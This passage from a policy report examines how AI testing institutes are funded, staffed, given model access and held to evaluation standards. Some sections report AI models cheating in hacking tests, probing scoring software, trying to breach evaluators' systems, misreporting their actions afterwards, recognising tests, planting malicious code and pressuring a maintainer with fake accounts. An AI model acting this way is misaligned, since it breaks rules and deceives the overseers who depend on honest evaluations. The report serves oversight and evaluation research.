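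- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover most of its budget, which is more than $900 million a year, from the companies it licenses.
- Britain's Financial Conduct Authority raises its whole budget, about £780 million in 2025–26, from financial firms.

AI testing needs small sums by comparison. If the largest developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.05% levy on it would raise $50 million, five times CAISI's appropriation.

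These regulators can withhold something companies need, such as approval for a drug or permission to run a reactor, but CAISI and AISI can't. A levy would therefore need a new law, like the American draft that would let the centre charge large frontier developers. Companies might expect something in return, perhaps a certificate or a faster test.

Every five years, Congress renews the fees that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration, after the agency and the industry have negotiated goals for how quickly it will review applications. The fees brought in many more reviewers and shortened the wait for new drugs, but they also gave the industry a regular say in the agency's priorities. A testing institute with similar deadlines would be under pressure to finish before a model's release, even if its testers wanted another month.

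Congress lets the drug regulator collect fees from companies only if the regulator's ordinary appropriation stays above a set level, so the fees can't replace public funding. Without such a rule, a levy for AI testing might leave an institute with no more money than before.

A levy is also riskier when few companies pay it. Thousands of firms fund the Financial Conduct Authority, so it can act against any one of them without endangering its budget. But five or six developers might provide nearly all of an AI levy. If one of them paid 40% and then moved its headquarters, merged with a rival or won a court case against the levy, the institute would immediately face a funding crisis. A government can reduce this risk by collecting the levy through its tax authority and paying the institute a fixed sum, whatever the companies pay that year.

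Under EU law, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. It raised about €45 million in the first year, but companies that reported a loss paid nothing. In 2025 an EU court annulled the charges for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. Frontier AI developers often spend more than they earn, so a levy on profit could miss some of the companies that create the most work for testers. Revenue or computing use would be a better base, but a levy on either would still miss foreign developers who publish open-weight models and sell nothing in the country.

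### Credits from the companies

AI companies can also offer help in kind. The British biosecurity lab, which will be an independent non-profit, will have up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is putting in. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) described the offer as a mixture of computing, credits for using the companies' models, and technical support.

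The £200 million is a maximum, and it probably overstates both the cost to the companies and the benefit to the lab. A developer can value credits at its list prices, which are higher than what it pays to run the model. The lab can't use credits for salaries or laboratory equipment, and it may choose a donor's model when a competitor's would work better. Still, a lab that processes huge amounts of biological data would otherwise pay for a lot of computing, so even half the promised amount could be very useful.

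The lab will mostly use the companies' models as tools to look for dangerous pathogens. AISI and CAISI have to judge those models, so accepting the same gift would create a much more serious conflict of interest for them. Testers who depended on a developer's credits would know that a harsh report could make their next evaluation unaffordable, and this could influence what they write even if the developer never threatened anyone.

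Unless the contract prevents it, a developer that provides credits can also see which questions testers send to its model and how often, and could train the next version to do well on those questions. Such training would be hard to detect from outside.

Institutes need some help from developers, because an unreleased model has no market price and only its developer can provide it. For models already on sale, an institute can stay independent by paying list price from its own budget. At the roughly $10 per attempt that AISI has reported, this is cheap for ordinary tests and expensive only for the longest ones. Where free access is unavoidable, the agreement should fix the amount before testing starts, forbid the company to withdraw it because of the results, and bar the company from looking at the testers' prompts. The institute should publish the value of what it received along with its findings.

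An institute with money from several sources can limit the damage from losing one by using each source for costs that end when the money does. Its core testers and managers need the regular appropriation, because they would take years to replace. A one-off grant suits a secure laboratory or a new set of tasks, if someone has budgeted for upkeep. Client agencies can pay for tests that only they need. If an institute has to use temporary money for salaries, it should tell its finance ministry at least one budget round ahead when the money will run out and how many testers would leave.

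## Hiring testers and securing access to models and computers

A testing institute needs skilled staff, models to test and computers to run the tests on. It can hire the staff and buy most of the computers, but it has to negotiate for access to any model that isn't yet on sale. A shortage of one makes the others less useful. An institute with early access but too few engineers will probably underestimate what a model can do, because drawing out a model's full abilities takes skill and time. An institute with good engineers but no early access can't start testing a model until its public release. Without secure computers, an institute can't safely run tests in which an AI agent attacks computer systems.

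### Government pay and company pay

IFP thinks CAISI's scientists and engineers need at least GS-15 pay, and that senior researchers and team leaders need more. GS-15 is the highest grade on the General Schedule, the ordinary pay scale for US federal staff. Its top salary is $195,200, the figure IFP used to estimate CAISI's budget. NIST can pay more by creating special posts for senior scientists and specialists, which paid up to $225,700 in 2025, or by using the excepted service, which lets agencies hire outside the normal competitive process.

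AISI gets around British pay limits by keeping base salaries at civil service levels and adding a "technical talent allowance", which staff receive as ordinary pay. At the lowest level in the advert *Cyber Security researcher*, the package is £65,000 to £75,000, of which £35,720 is base salary. At the highest level in *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the base is £68,770 and the allowance is £76,230, for a total of £145,000. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to *Research Engineer*, another AISI advert.

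The allowance costs AISI less than an equal rise in base salary would, because AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary alone. Someone whose base salary and allowance total £145,000 gets about £19,900 a year towards a pension, instead of the £42,000 they would get if it were all base salary.

| Employer | Annual pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| AISI, most offers | $87,000–$195,000 (£65,000–£145,000) |
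| US government, top of GS-15 (2025) | $195,200 |
| US government, senior scientific posts (2025) | Up to $225,700 |
| Leading US developers, research engineers (2025) | Often $300,000–$500,000, plus shares |

AISI pays well by civil service standards, but its highest salary level only matches the ordinary limit for US government pay. The developers' figures are typical base salaries from job adverts at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and these salaries have probably risen since. Even the lower figure is about 50% above the top of GS-15.

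Neither government can match the companies' pay, so both have to offer something else. AISI advertises the chance to work on several developers' models, publish research and avoid commercial pressure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think it has attracted top technical people despite the lower salaries. AISI seems more worried about pay than they are. In mid-2026 it advertised a £44,620 job leading its work on pay and retention, which it called "top priorities" for its director and chief technical officer.

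### Hiring rules and staff numbers

An institute can also lose candidates by hiring too slowly. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates recruitment to the British civil service, which normally requires open competition. When AISI asked for help in 2024, the commission tried out "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of specialists without open competition if the roles and interviews met agreed conditions.

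The commission monitored these appointments and later allowed more of them. It publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, so outsiders can check whether AISI is using them to hire friends. The commission has since offered the same approach to other organisations. A new institute would do well to ask its own regulator for something similar before advertising its first job.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. But British security clearance usually requires at least two years' residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. In its cyber job advert, AISI asks recruits to stay at least 24 months. A researcher who moved to Britain for the job and left after two years would leave at about the time they first qualified for clearance.

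CAISI employs only US citizens, which simplifies classified work but rules out many researchers at American companies. It also requires most staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

When testers stay only a short time, an institute is permanently understaffed. If every tester stays for two years and each replacement takes three months to find, each post is empty for three months in every 27. An institute with 100 technical posts would have about 11 vacant at any time and would need to hire almost one person a week.

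| Institute | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 100 | Technical staff only |
| CAISI | No published figure; probably 20 to 40 | All staff |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | All staff, including lawyers and policy specialists |

The estimate of CAISI's staff comes from its budget. At IFP's cost per post and with the same shares for computing and contracts, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. Transformer's report that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff is consistent with that range. The EU figure looks larger than AISI's, but most of the EU office's staff don't test models.

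AISI has recently lost several senior people. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. In October it was looking for a research director. At least four of the eight listings in AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* were invitations to express interest rather than definite vacancies. AISI may be collecting candidates before it gets the extra £120 million.

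CAISI's position is worse. In March it was inviting AI experts to apply (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). By 30 September, none of the six teams listed in NIST's *Careers at CAISI* was hiring. ABC News reported departures in November, when the centre still had no permanent head. A centre that isn't replacing departing staff will lose knowledge of its own tests, and a later budget increase won't quickly restore it.

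### Borrowing people and buying work

An institute that can't hire enough staff can borrow people, fund fellowships, pay contractors or give grants. The US government can borrow researchers from universities and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and agencies can lend each other staff without charge. IFP calls these loans piecemeal and doubts they could sustain even its smaller version of CAISI. CAISI's Applied Systems team takes part in a National Academies research fellowship, which has application rounds in February and August.

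Each arrangement can create a conflict of interest:

| Option | Possible conflict | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a university or agency | The person may favour their home employer's projects | Managers at the institute assign the work |
| Secondment from a developer | The person could see a rival's unreleased model | Keep them away from all model testing |
| Fellowship | A fellow may want a job at a developer they are testing | Fellows disclose job applications and change projects |
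| Contractor | The firm may also sell services to developers | Disclose clients, and keep some test questions from the firm |
| Research grant | Researchers who want another grant may avoid criticising the institute | Outside reviewers choose the winners |

Contracted testing is hard to keep independent because the firms that know most about testing often work for developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and agencies may use DualChem to judge both Meta's models and its competitors'. This doesn't mean the benchmark is biased, but CAISI can reduce the risk of bias by checking the questions itself and adding some that Scale hasn't seen.

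Grants suit research better than urgent tests, because an institute can't easily redirect a university team when a new model arrives. AISI has more than £15 million for outside research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn it against becoming a research funder, and would prefer its technical staff to concentrate on work that nobody else can do. But grants can also pay for work that AISI couldn't staff itself, so the warning seems most relevant if managing them takes up testers' time.

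Permanent staff can also have conflicts of interest. US law bars federal employees from official work on matters that affect their own finances, so someone hired from an AI developer may need to sell their shares in the company before testing its models. This can be difficult if the company is private and rarely lets employees sell.

The usual way to handle a conflict of interest is recusal, which means stepping aside from particular decisions. In 2026 Matt Clifford, who chairs Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), took a senior lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep his public post. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to manage. They probably are at a testing institute, which has only five or six developers to test. A director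 who stepped aside from decisions about one developer would miss a large part of the work and would still make budget decisions that affected all of them.

### What a testing agreement covers

A testing agreement sets out what a developer will provide and what the institute may do with it. The detailed terms are mostly confidential.

The access agreement should identify the version the institute will test and the date access starts. Developers often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers may examine a version the public never uses. The agreement can require the developer to list later changes and give the institute a day or two with the final version to repeat the most important tests.

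The institute should test the model without its safeguards to measure what it can do, and with them to measure how well the safeguards work. Testing safeguards can benefit the developer directly. Beaumont (2025) reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests.

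Testers also need to know whether the developer trained the model on puzzles similar to those in the test. They need any written reasoning the model produces, because it may show that the model recognised the test, which may change its behaviour. Developers often hide this reasoning from ordinary customers, so the agreement should state whether testers can read it.

The confidentiality terms of an access agreement need to protect the developer's trade secrets and stop the developer from training on the institute's test questions. The agreement should let the developer correct errors and remove genuine secrets before publication, but not veto an unfavourable conclusion.

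Finally, the agreement should fix how long the institute has access and how many tokens it can use per minute. METR's experience suggests that an ordinary evaluation takes one to two weeks, so three days' access would allow only a quick check. A low token limit can be just as restrictive. At 1 million tokens a minute, the 50 billion tokens in the earlier example would take almost five weeks. Finishing in a week would require about 5 million a minute.

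### The agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

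CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which a spokesperson told Axios were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). In all, CAISI had arrangements with five leading American developers, but not with Meta.

AISI works with most of the same companies. According to Beaumont, the British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and all three memoranda include commitments to work with AISI. In late 2025 AISI also began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data, joint publications and methods for monitoring a model's reasoning. Such partnerships help testers understand better how a model works, but AISI must avoid softening a test report to protect a joint project.

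CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. These numbers don't show which institute does more, because CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times for different risks. They also don't show how long the testers had or which tests they had to leave out.

### The limits of voluntary access

AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model in early September 2026, and AISI missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. Anthropic had made the model available only to certain American organisations.

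On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

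The administration reversed its position on 11 October or shortly before, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days. They seem to count from Politico's report, but AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks by then.

A British law requiring developers to cooperate would help with a reluctant company, but it might not have prevented this dispute. The US government can use export controls to stop an American company from sharing a model abroad, and earlier in the year it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If the two governments made conflicting demands, an American developer would probably obey the US government. An institute outside the United States may therefore need an agreement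 with Washington as much as it needs agreements with companies.

Such an agreement could let close allies test a model at the same time as American agencies, under the same security rules. The United States could benefit because a second team may find weaknesses that the first missed.

A company can also limit access without refusing it, by providing a model late, setting a low rate limit, hiding the model's written reasoning or leaving its safeguards in place. Testers may still say they had early access, even though they couldn't answer their main question. A test report should therefore describe the conditions of access as well as the results.

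Models that companies keep for their own use are a bigger gap. Pre-deployment testing usually starts because a developer plans a release, so a model used only for the company's own research may never trigger it, even though the model could still steal data or attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's internal tests.

CAISI has evaluated some leading models that remain unreleased, so voluntary agreements can cover more than models planned for release. But outsiders can't tell how many internal models CAISI hasn't seen. An agreement could partly address this by requiring a developer to notify the institute when a model passes a set level of ability or is first used inside the company, even if the developer doesn't plan to release it.

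An institute that loses early access can still test open-weight models to learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Such tests can't show what a new closed model adds, or how well its developer has protected it.

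### Public supercomputers and secure machines

AISI says it has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, which are part of a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. University researchers and companies also use the programme, so that sum isn't part of AISI's budget. The best-known machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips.

These computers are useful when testers have a model's parameters. AISI can run an open-weight model on them, remove its safeguards through further training, or train small models with hidden flaws to see whether its tests find the flaws. AISI could instead rent processors from private companies at market prices.

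Running an open model takes only a small part of a supercomputer like Isambard-AI. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory. Isambard-AI's chips have 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, so 11 could hold the model, with a few more for working space. A small country could rent that many. Priority access to thousands of chips matters more for research that involves training models.

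Closed models normally run on machines that their developers own or rent, so even an institute with a public supercomputer needs access from the developer, such as Anthropic for Mythos 5.1. The institute sends each prompt over a network and either pays for tokens or uses free access from the developer. Supercomputer time doesn't reduce the bill for these tokens, so a budget should list the two separately.

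CAISI's agreements are a partial exception, because testing in a classified facility may require the developer to install its model on government-approved machines. This gives the government more control over the tests, but the developer still decides whether to provide the model and which version to install.

Even when it tests a closed model, the institute needs secure machines of its own. The model runs on the developer's computers, but the agent carries out its commands inside the institute's sandbox. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case in its July 2026 incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in outside software and created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no harm, and AISI has since strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring.

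A supercomputer shared with hundreds of other researchers is a poor place for such a test. An institute can study models that only produce text on the shared machine, and use a separate network for agents that can run commands.

### Checking whether an institute has real access

Announcements of partnerships say little about what testers can actually do. An outsider can learn more by looking for answers to these questions in the institute's reports:

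- Did it test the latest model from each leading developer before release, and for how many days?
- Did it test a version without safeguards as well as the final one?
- Could testers read the model's reasoning and find out whether similar tasks were in its training data?
- Did it have enough speed and computing time to finish its planned tests?
- Has it tested any models that developers use only internally?
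- Can it publish a critical finding without the developer's permission?

On the first question, AISI had a good record until September 2026, when it missed Mythos 5.1. CAISI does better on the fifth question because it has tested unreleased models, but the reported pause in its publications makes most of the other answers impossible to check. An institute that can't publish its results could still release a yearly table of which developers gave it access, how early and on what terms. The table would reveal few secrets and would make it easy to spot a developer that had started to withdraw its cooperation.

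## Testing without settled standards

AI testers mostly have to work out for themselves what counts as a sound test, even at an institute with skilled engineers and early access to a model. A laboratory that checks electrical plugs or drinking water can usually look this up in a published standard.

A complete testing standard specifies what to measure, how to measure it, how much error to allow and which result triggers action. England's breath test for drivers covers all four. Police use an approved machine to measure alcohol in the breath, and the legal limit has long been 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres. Police have traditionally not prosecuted drivers who score below 40, which allows for error in the machine.

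A similar limit for hacking ability would be hard to set and apply. There is no agreed unit of hacking skill, and two institutes that use different tools and computing budgets can get very different scores from the same model. Even with an agreed method, a model that succeeded in 47 of 100 attempts would have a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 57%, so testers couldn't tell whether it exceeded a 50% limit and should be restricted.

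Governments also rarely say what test score would make them act. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

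### Methods, management standards and legal thresholds

People use the word "standard" for several kinds of document, and confusing them makes AI testing look more settled than it is.

In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft method for automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. When CAISI introduced the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

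A management standard sets out how an organisation should run itself. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible for risks, assesses how its systems affect others and audits itself regularly. An outside firm can certify that the company follows these procedures, but a certified company could still release a model that can carry out a cyberattack.

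The EU and California base some legal duties on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose computation partly because developers can count it and there was no accepted measure of danger. A dangerous model trained with less computation would fall below both thresholds, though the European Commission can designate such a model individually. To regulate by test score instead, a government would first need a reliable way to measure danger.

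Settled testing methods are scarce partly because standards committees usually take years to agree, while developers release new models every few months. The need for secrecy is another obstacle, because published questions may end up in the next model's training data and ruin the test. Crash tests don't have this problem, since cars get safer when manufacturers design for a published test. Standards bodies can still agree on how to write, run and report an AI test while each institute keeps its own questions secret.

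### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks in 445 articles from leading research conferences. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so many published rankings may partly reflect chance.

The review also gives examples of tests that are narrower than they look. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on a mathematics benchmark that reuses their questions is weak evidence that a model can handle harder arithmetic. The review covers academic benchmarks. Government tests may be better or worse, but outsiders can't check because institutes keep most of their own tests private.

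DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with CAISI, has a similar problem. It came out 20 months after the two announced their partnership, and the government chose the subject. Experts assembled its 600 questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein.

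Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern.

Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. DualChem doesn't measure this directly, because it scores the model's answers without involving any novices. A correct answer might be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. An agency could use DualChem to decide which models to test in an uplift study with human volunteers, but it would still need to run the study. The method for those studies is also unsettled, since NIST is taking comments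 on its draft until 22 February 2027.

*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on CAISI's January draft, argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Suppose two models each succeed in 60% of their attempts at 100 tasks. One solves the same 60 tasks every time, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any given task. A business might prefer the first model because it can learn which tasks to delegate. An institute concerned about hackers might worry more about the second, because an attacker who keeps trying could eventually get it to do all 100 tasks.

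### Leaked questions and unstable scores

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the international network of testing institutes (NAAIMES), recommends keeping test questions or answers private so that they stay out of training data. It adds that a model can benefit even from training on a test's format.

Testers can also inflate a score by trying several prompts and reporting the best one's score on the same questions, because part of the improvement will be luck. NAAIMES describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for a first look, using 70% to 80% to tune the prompts and settings, and saving 20% to 30% for the final score.

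Using separate tasks for tuning and final scoring is expensive if experts have to write every task. An institute with 100 hacking tasks might have only 25 left for the final score after tuning. If the model solved 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 41% to 77%. Scoring all 100 would narrow the interval to between 50% and 69% for the same success rate, but nobody could tell how much of the score came from tuning.

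The rule for combining attempts can change the result even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task and tries each one ten times:

| How testers count a task | Expected score | Who might use this score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all attempts | 30% | Someone who will try once |
| Solved if any attempt works | 97% | An attacker who can keep trying |
| Solved if at least six attempts work | 5% | Someone who can't tell which answer is right |

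All three scores are correct, so a report that gives only one of them without the rule could badly mislead a minister.

The same model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it. Some hosts compress the model to save money, and some limit how much text it can read at once. Results can vary between runs even when testers set the model's randomness to zero. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to record the host, the exact version and all the settings. It wants the same scoring rules for every model, but allows different prompts when testers want each model's best performance.

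Better statistics can show how much of a score is noise. NIST analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty. In many cases, these statistical models estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But they can't correct for a leaked test, because leaked answers raise scores and running the same questions again would repeat the error.

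### Models that cheat or recognise a test

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defined cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the scope of the task or against its rules. AISI looked for cheating in capture-the-flag hacking tests of five models. The tests allowed hacking only against the intended target, and AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

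An AI monitor read the full record of each run and flagged anything that broke the rules. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
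| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these as minimum rates because the monitor may have missed some attempts, although any remaining false alarms would inflate them. The ranking of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 would be about 11% to 18%, which includes the rates for the other two. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks how a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

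The table counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Before AISI publishes a capability result, its staff read transcripts by hand, and as far as they know no cheating has inflated a published score. This checking slows the work. Cheating can spoil an evaluation completely, and AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the target and probed the scoring software. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it had no solution. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI said the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. Having a human solve each task first would catch some of these faults, but not mistakes made later.

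When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. A testing standard should therefore require a complete record of a model's actions that someone independent of the developer can inspect.

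A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected one. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this can probably tell when it is being tested.

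NAAIMES advises testers to report any case where a model writes that it suspects a test. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no settled way to measure this. An institute could run the same task with and without obvious clues, such as a file named "evaluation". If the results differed greatly, the ordinary score would be a poor guide to how the model behaves with real users.

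### What standards bodies have built so far

NIST is trying to solve the problem of leaked questions with its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which a division outside CAISI launched in July 2026. Outside organisations provide unpublished data and a task to go with it, and developers volunteer their models. NIST then tests the models in a closed environment so that developers can't train on the data. It promises to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty.

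AITE is still tiny. It started with results from one model on three image-analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, none of which deals with dangerous abilities. NIST (2026) aims for hundreds of tests, but its road map gives no dates for the four phases because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations join. The evaluation period was due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

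CAISI's work on agents has a different aim. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) describes support for industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on how an agent can prove its identity. The first steps were requests for comment, with deadlines in March and April. The results could make agents safer to use, but only the research on security evaluations, a small part of the programme, would help an institute measure what an agent can do. One stated goal is to cement American dominance in AI, which may make other countries slower to adopt the results.

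The international network has worked more directly on common test methods. In a pilot exercise, the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tested a model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a larger exercise with two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members translated questions into ten languages to produce 6,000 new prompts. They also ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks for agents.

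The third exercise, in July 2025, was on agents. NAAIMES's *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States.

By February 2026, members had agreed on eight principles, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should state their purpose before they start, report their uncertainty and consider different languages. Members had not agreed on how much flexibility to allow in report templates, or on how to test a whole product instead of just the model inside it. They also disagreed about how much to publish. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.

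The network's July 2026 guidance is practical but narrow. It covers existing automated tests, but not how to build a test or interpret its results. It also excludes agents, safeguards and uplift studies, which make up much of the work at AISI and CAISI. Members plan to focus on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

European standards carry more legal weight, but they are late. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. Once the Commission approves a standard, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply with the matching rules. The two bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. That October, they shortened their procedures and aimed to finish by the end of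 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, largely because the standards weren't ready. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, most could take effect as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products as late as August 2028.

These standards deal with high-risk uses, so they would not give the EU's AI Office a way to test a frontier model. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has a voluntary code of practice. According to NAAIMES, the code requires evidence that evaluation results are sound, apply outside the test and can be reproduced by others. Developers still have to find tests that meet those requirements.

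### Waiting for agreement or publishing early

A testing institute can wait for experts and companies to agree on a method, or publish a provisional one and revise it. Agreement makes a standard easier to adopt and harder for a company to challenge. The Senate bill from Young and Cantwell takes the first approach, directing CAISI to support "voluntary, consensus-based" standards for testing. It would also have the centre check whether existing metrics work, a sensible step before standardising them.

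However, waiting for standards leaves officials to decide without comparable results. Each developer can choose the tests that suit its own model, and a company that expects to do badly has a reason to prolong the discussion. The European delays also left companies preparing for legal duties without an agreed way to show compliance.

CAISI moved faster with NIST AI 800-2. It released the draft in January 2026, and by July the network had built its own guidance on it, so testers in ten jurisdictions had something to use and criticise within six months. The comparison with Europe is a little unfair, because a voluntary draft needs much less care than a document with legal effects.

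Publishing a draft method early also has risks. A company may build software around a method that changes a year later, and scores from the old and new versions may not be comparable. Officials may forget the draft's warnings and treat a pass as proof of safety. If a legislature writes the draft into law, testers might have to keep using it after they know it is wrong.

An institute can limit these problems by giving each method a version number and an expiry date. When it replaces a test, it can run the old and new versions on the same three or four models, so that readers can see how much of a change in scores comes from the test. This adds to computing costs, but without it the institute would lose its record of progress whenever it improved a test.

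Publishing measurement methods early is usually better, because testers learn most of a method's faults by using it. Governments should take longer to set legal thresholds, but they can still act on a provisional test if the consequences are mild and easy to reverse. For example, a high score might trigger a second evaluation with more attempts and human experts, and only the second result could lead to restrictions on the model.

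### Accrediting outside testers

Government institutes can't test every model and product, so private firms will probably do much of the work. An official body can accredit these firms, which means checking their competence before others rely on their results. Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed a system for this in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and choose which firm audits which developer. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees.

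Under the AI proposal, the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, because a developer that hires its own can replace one that writes harsh reports. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate bonds. The final law left the decision to the securities regulator, which never set up the board, so the AI proposal may also struggle to overcome opposition from the companies it would affect.

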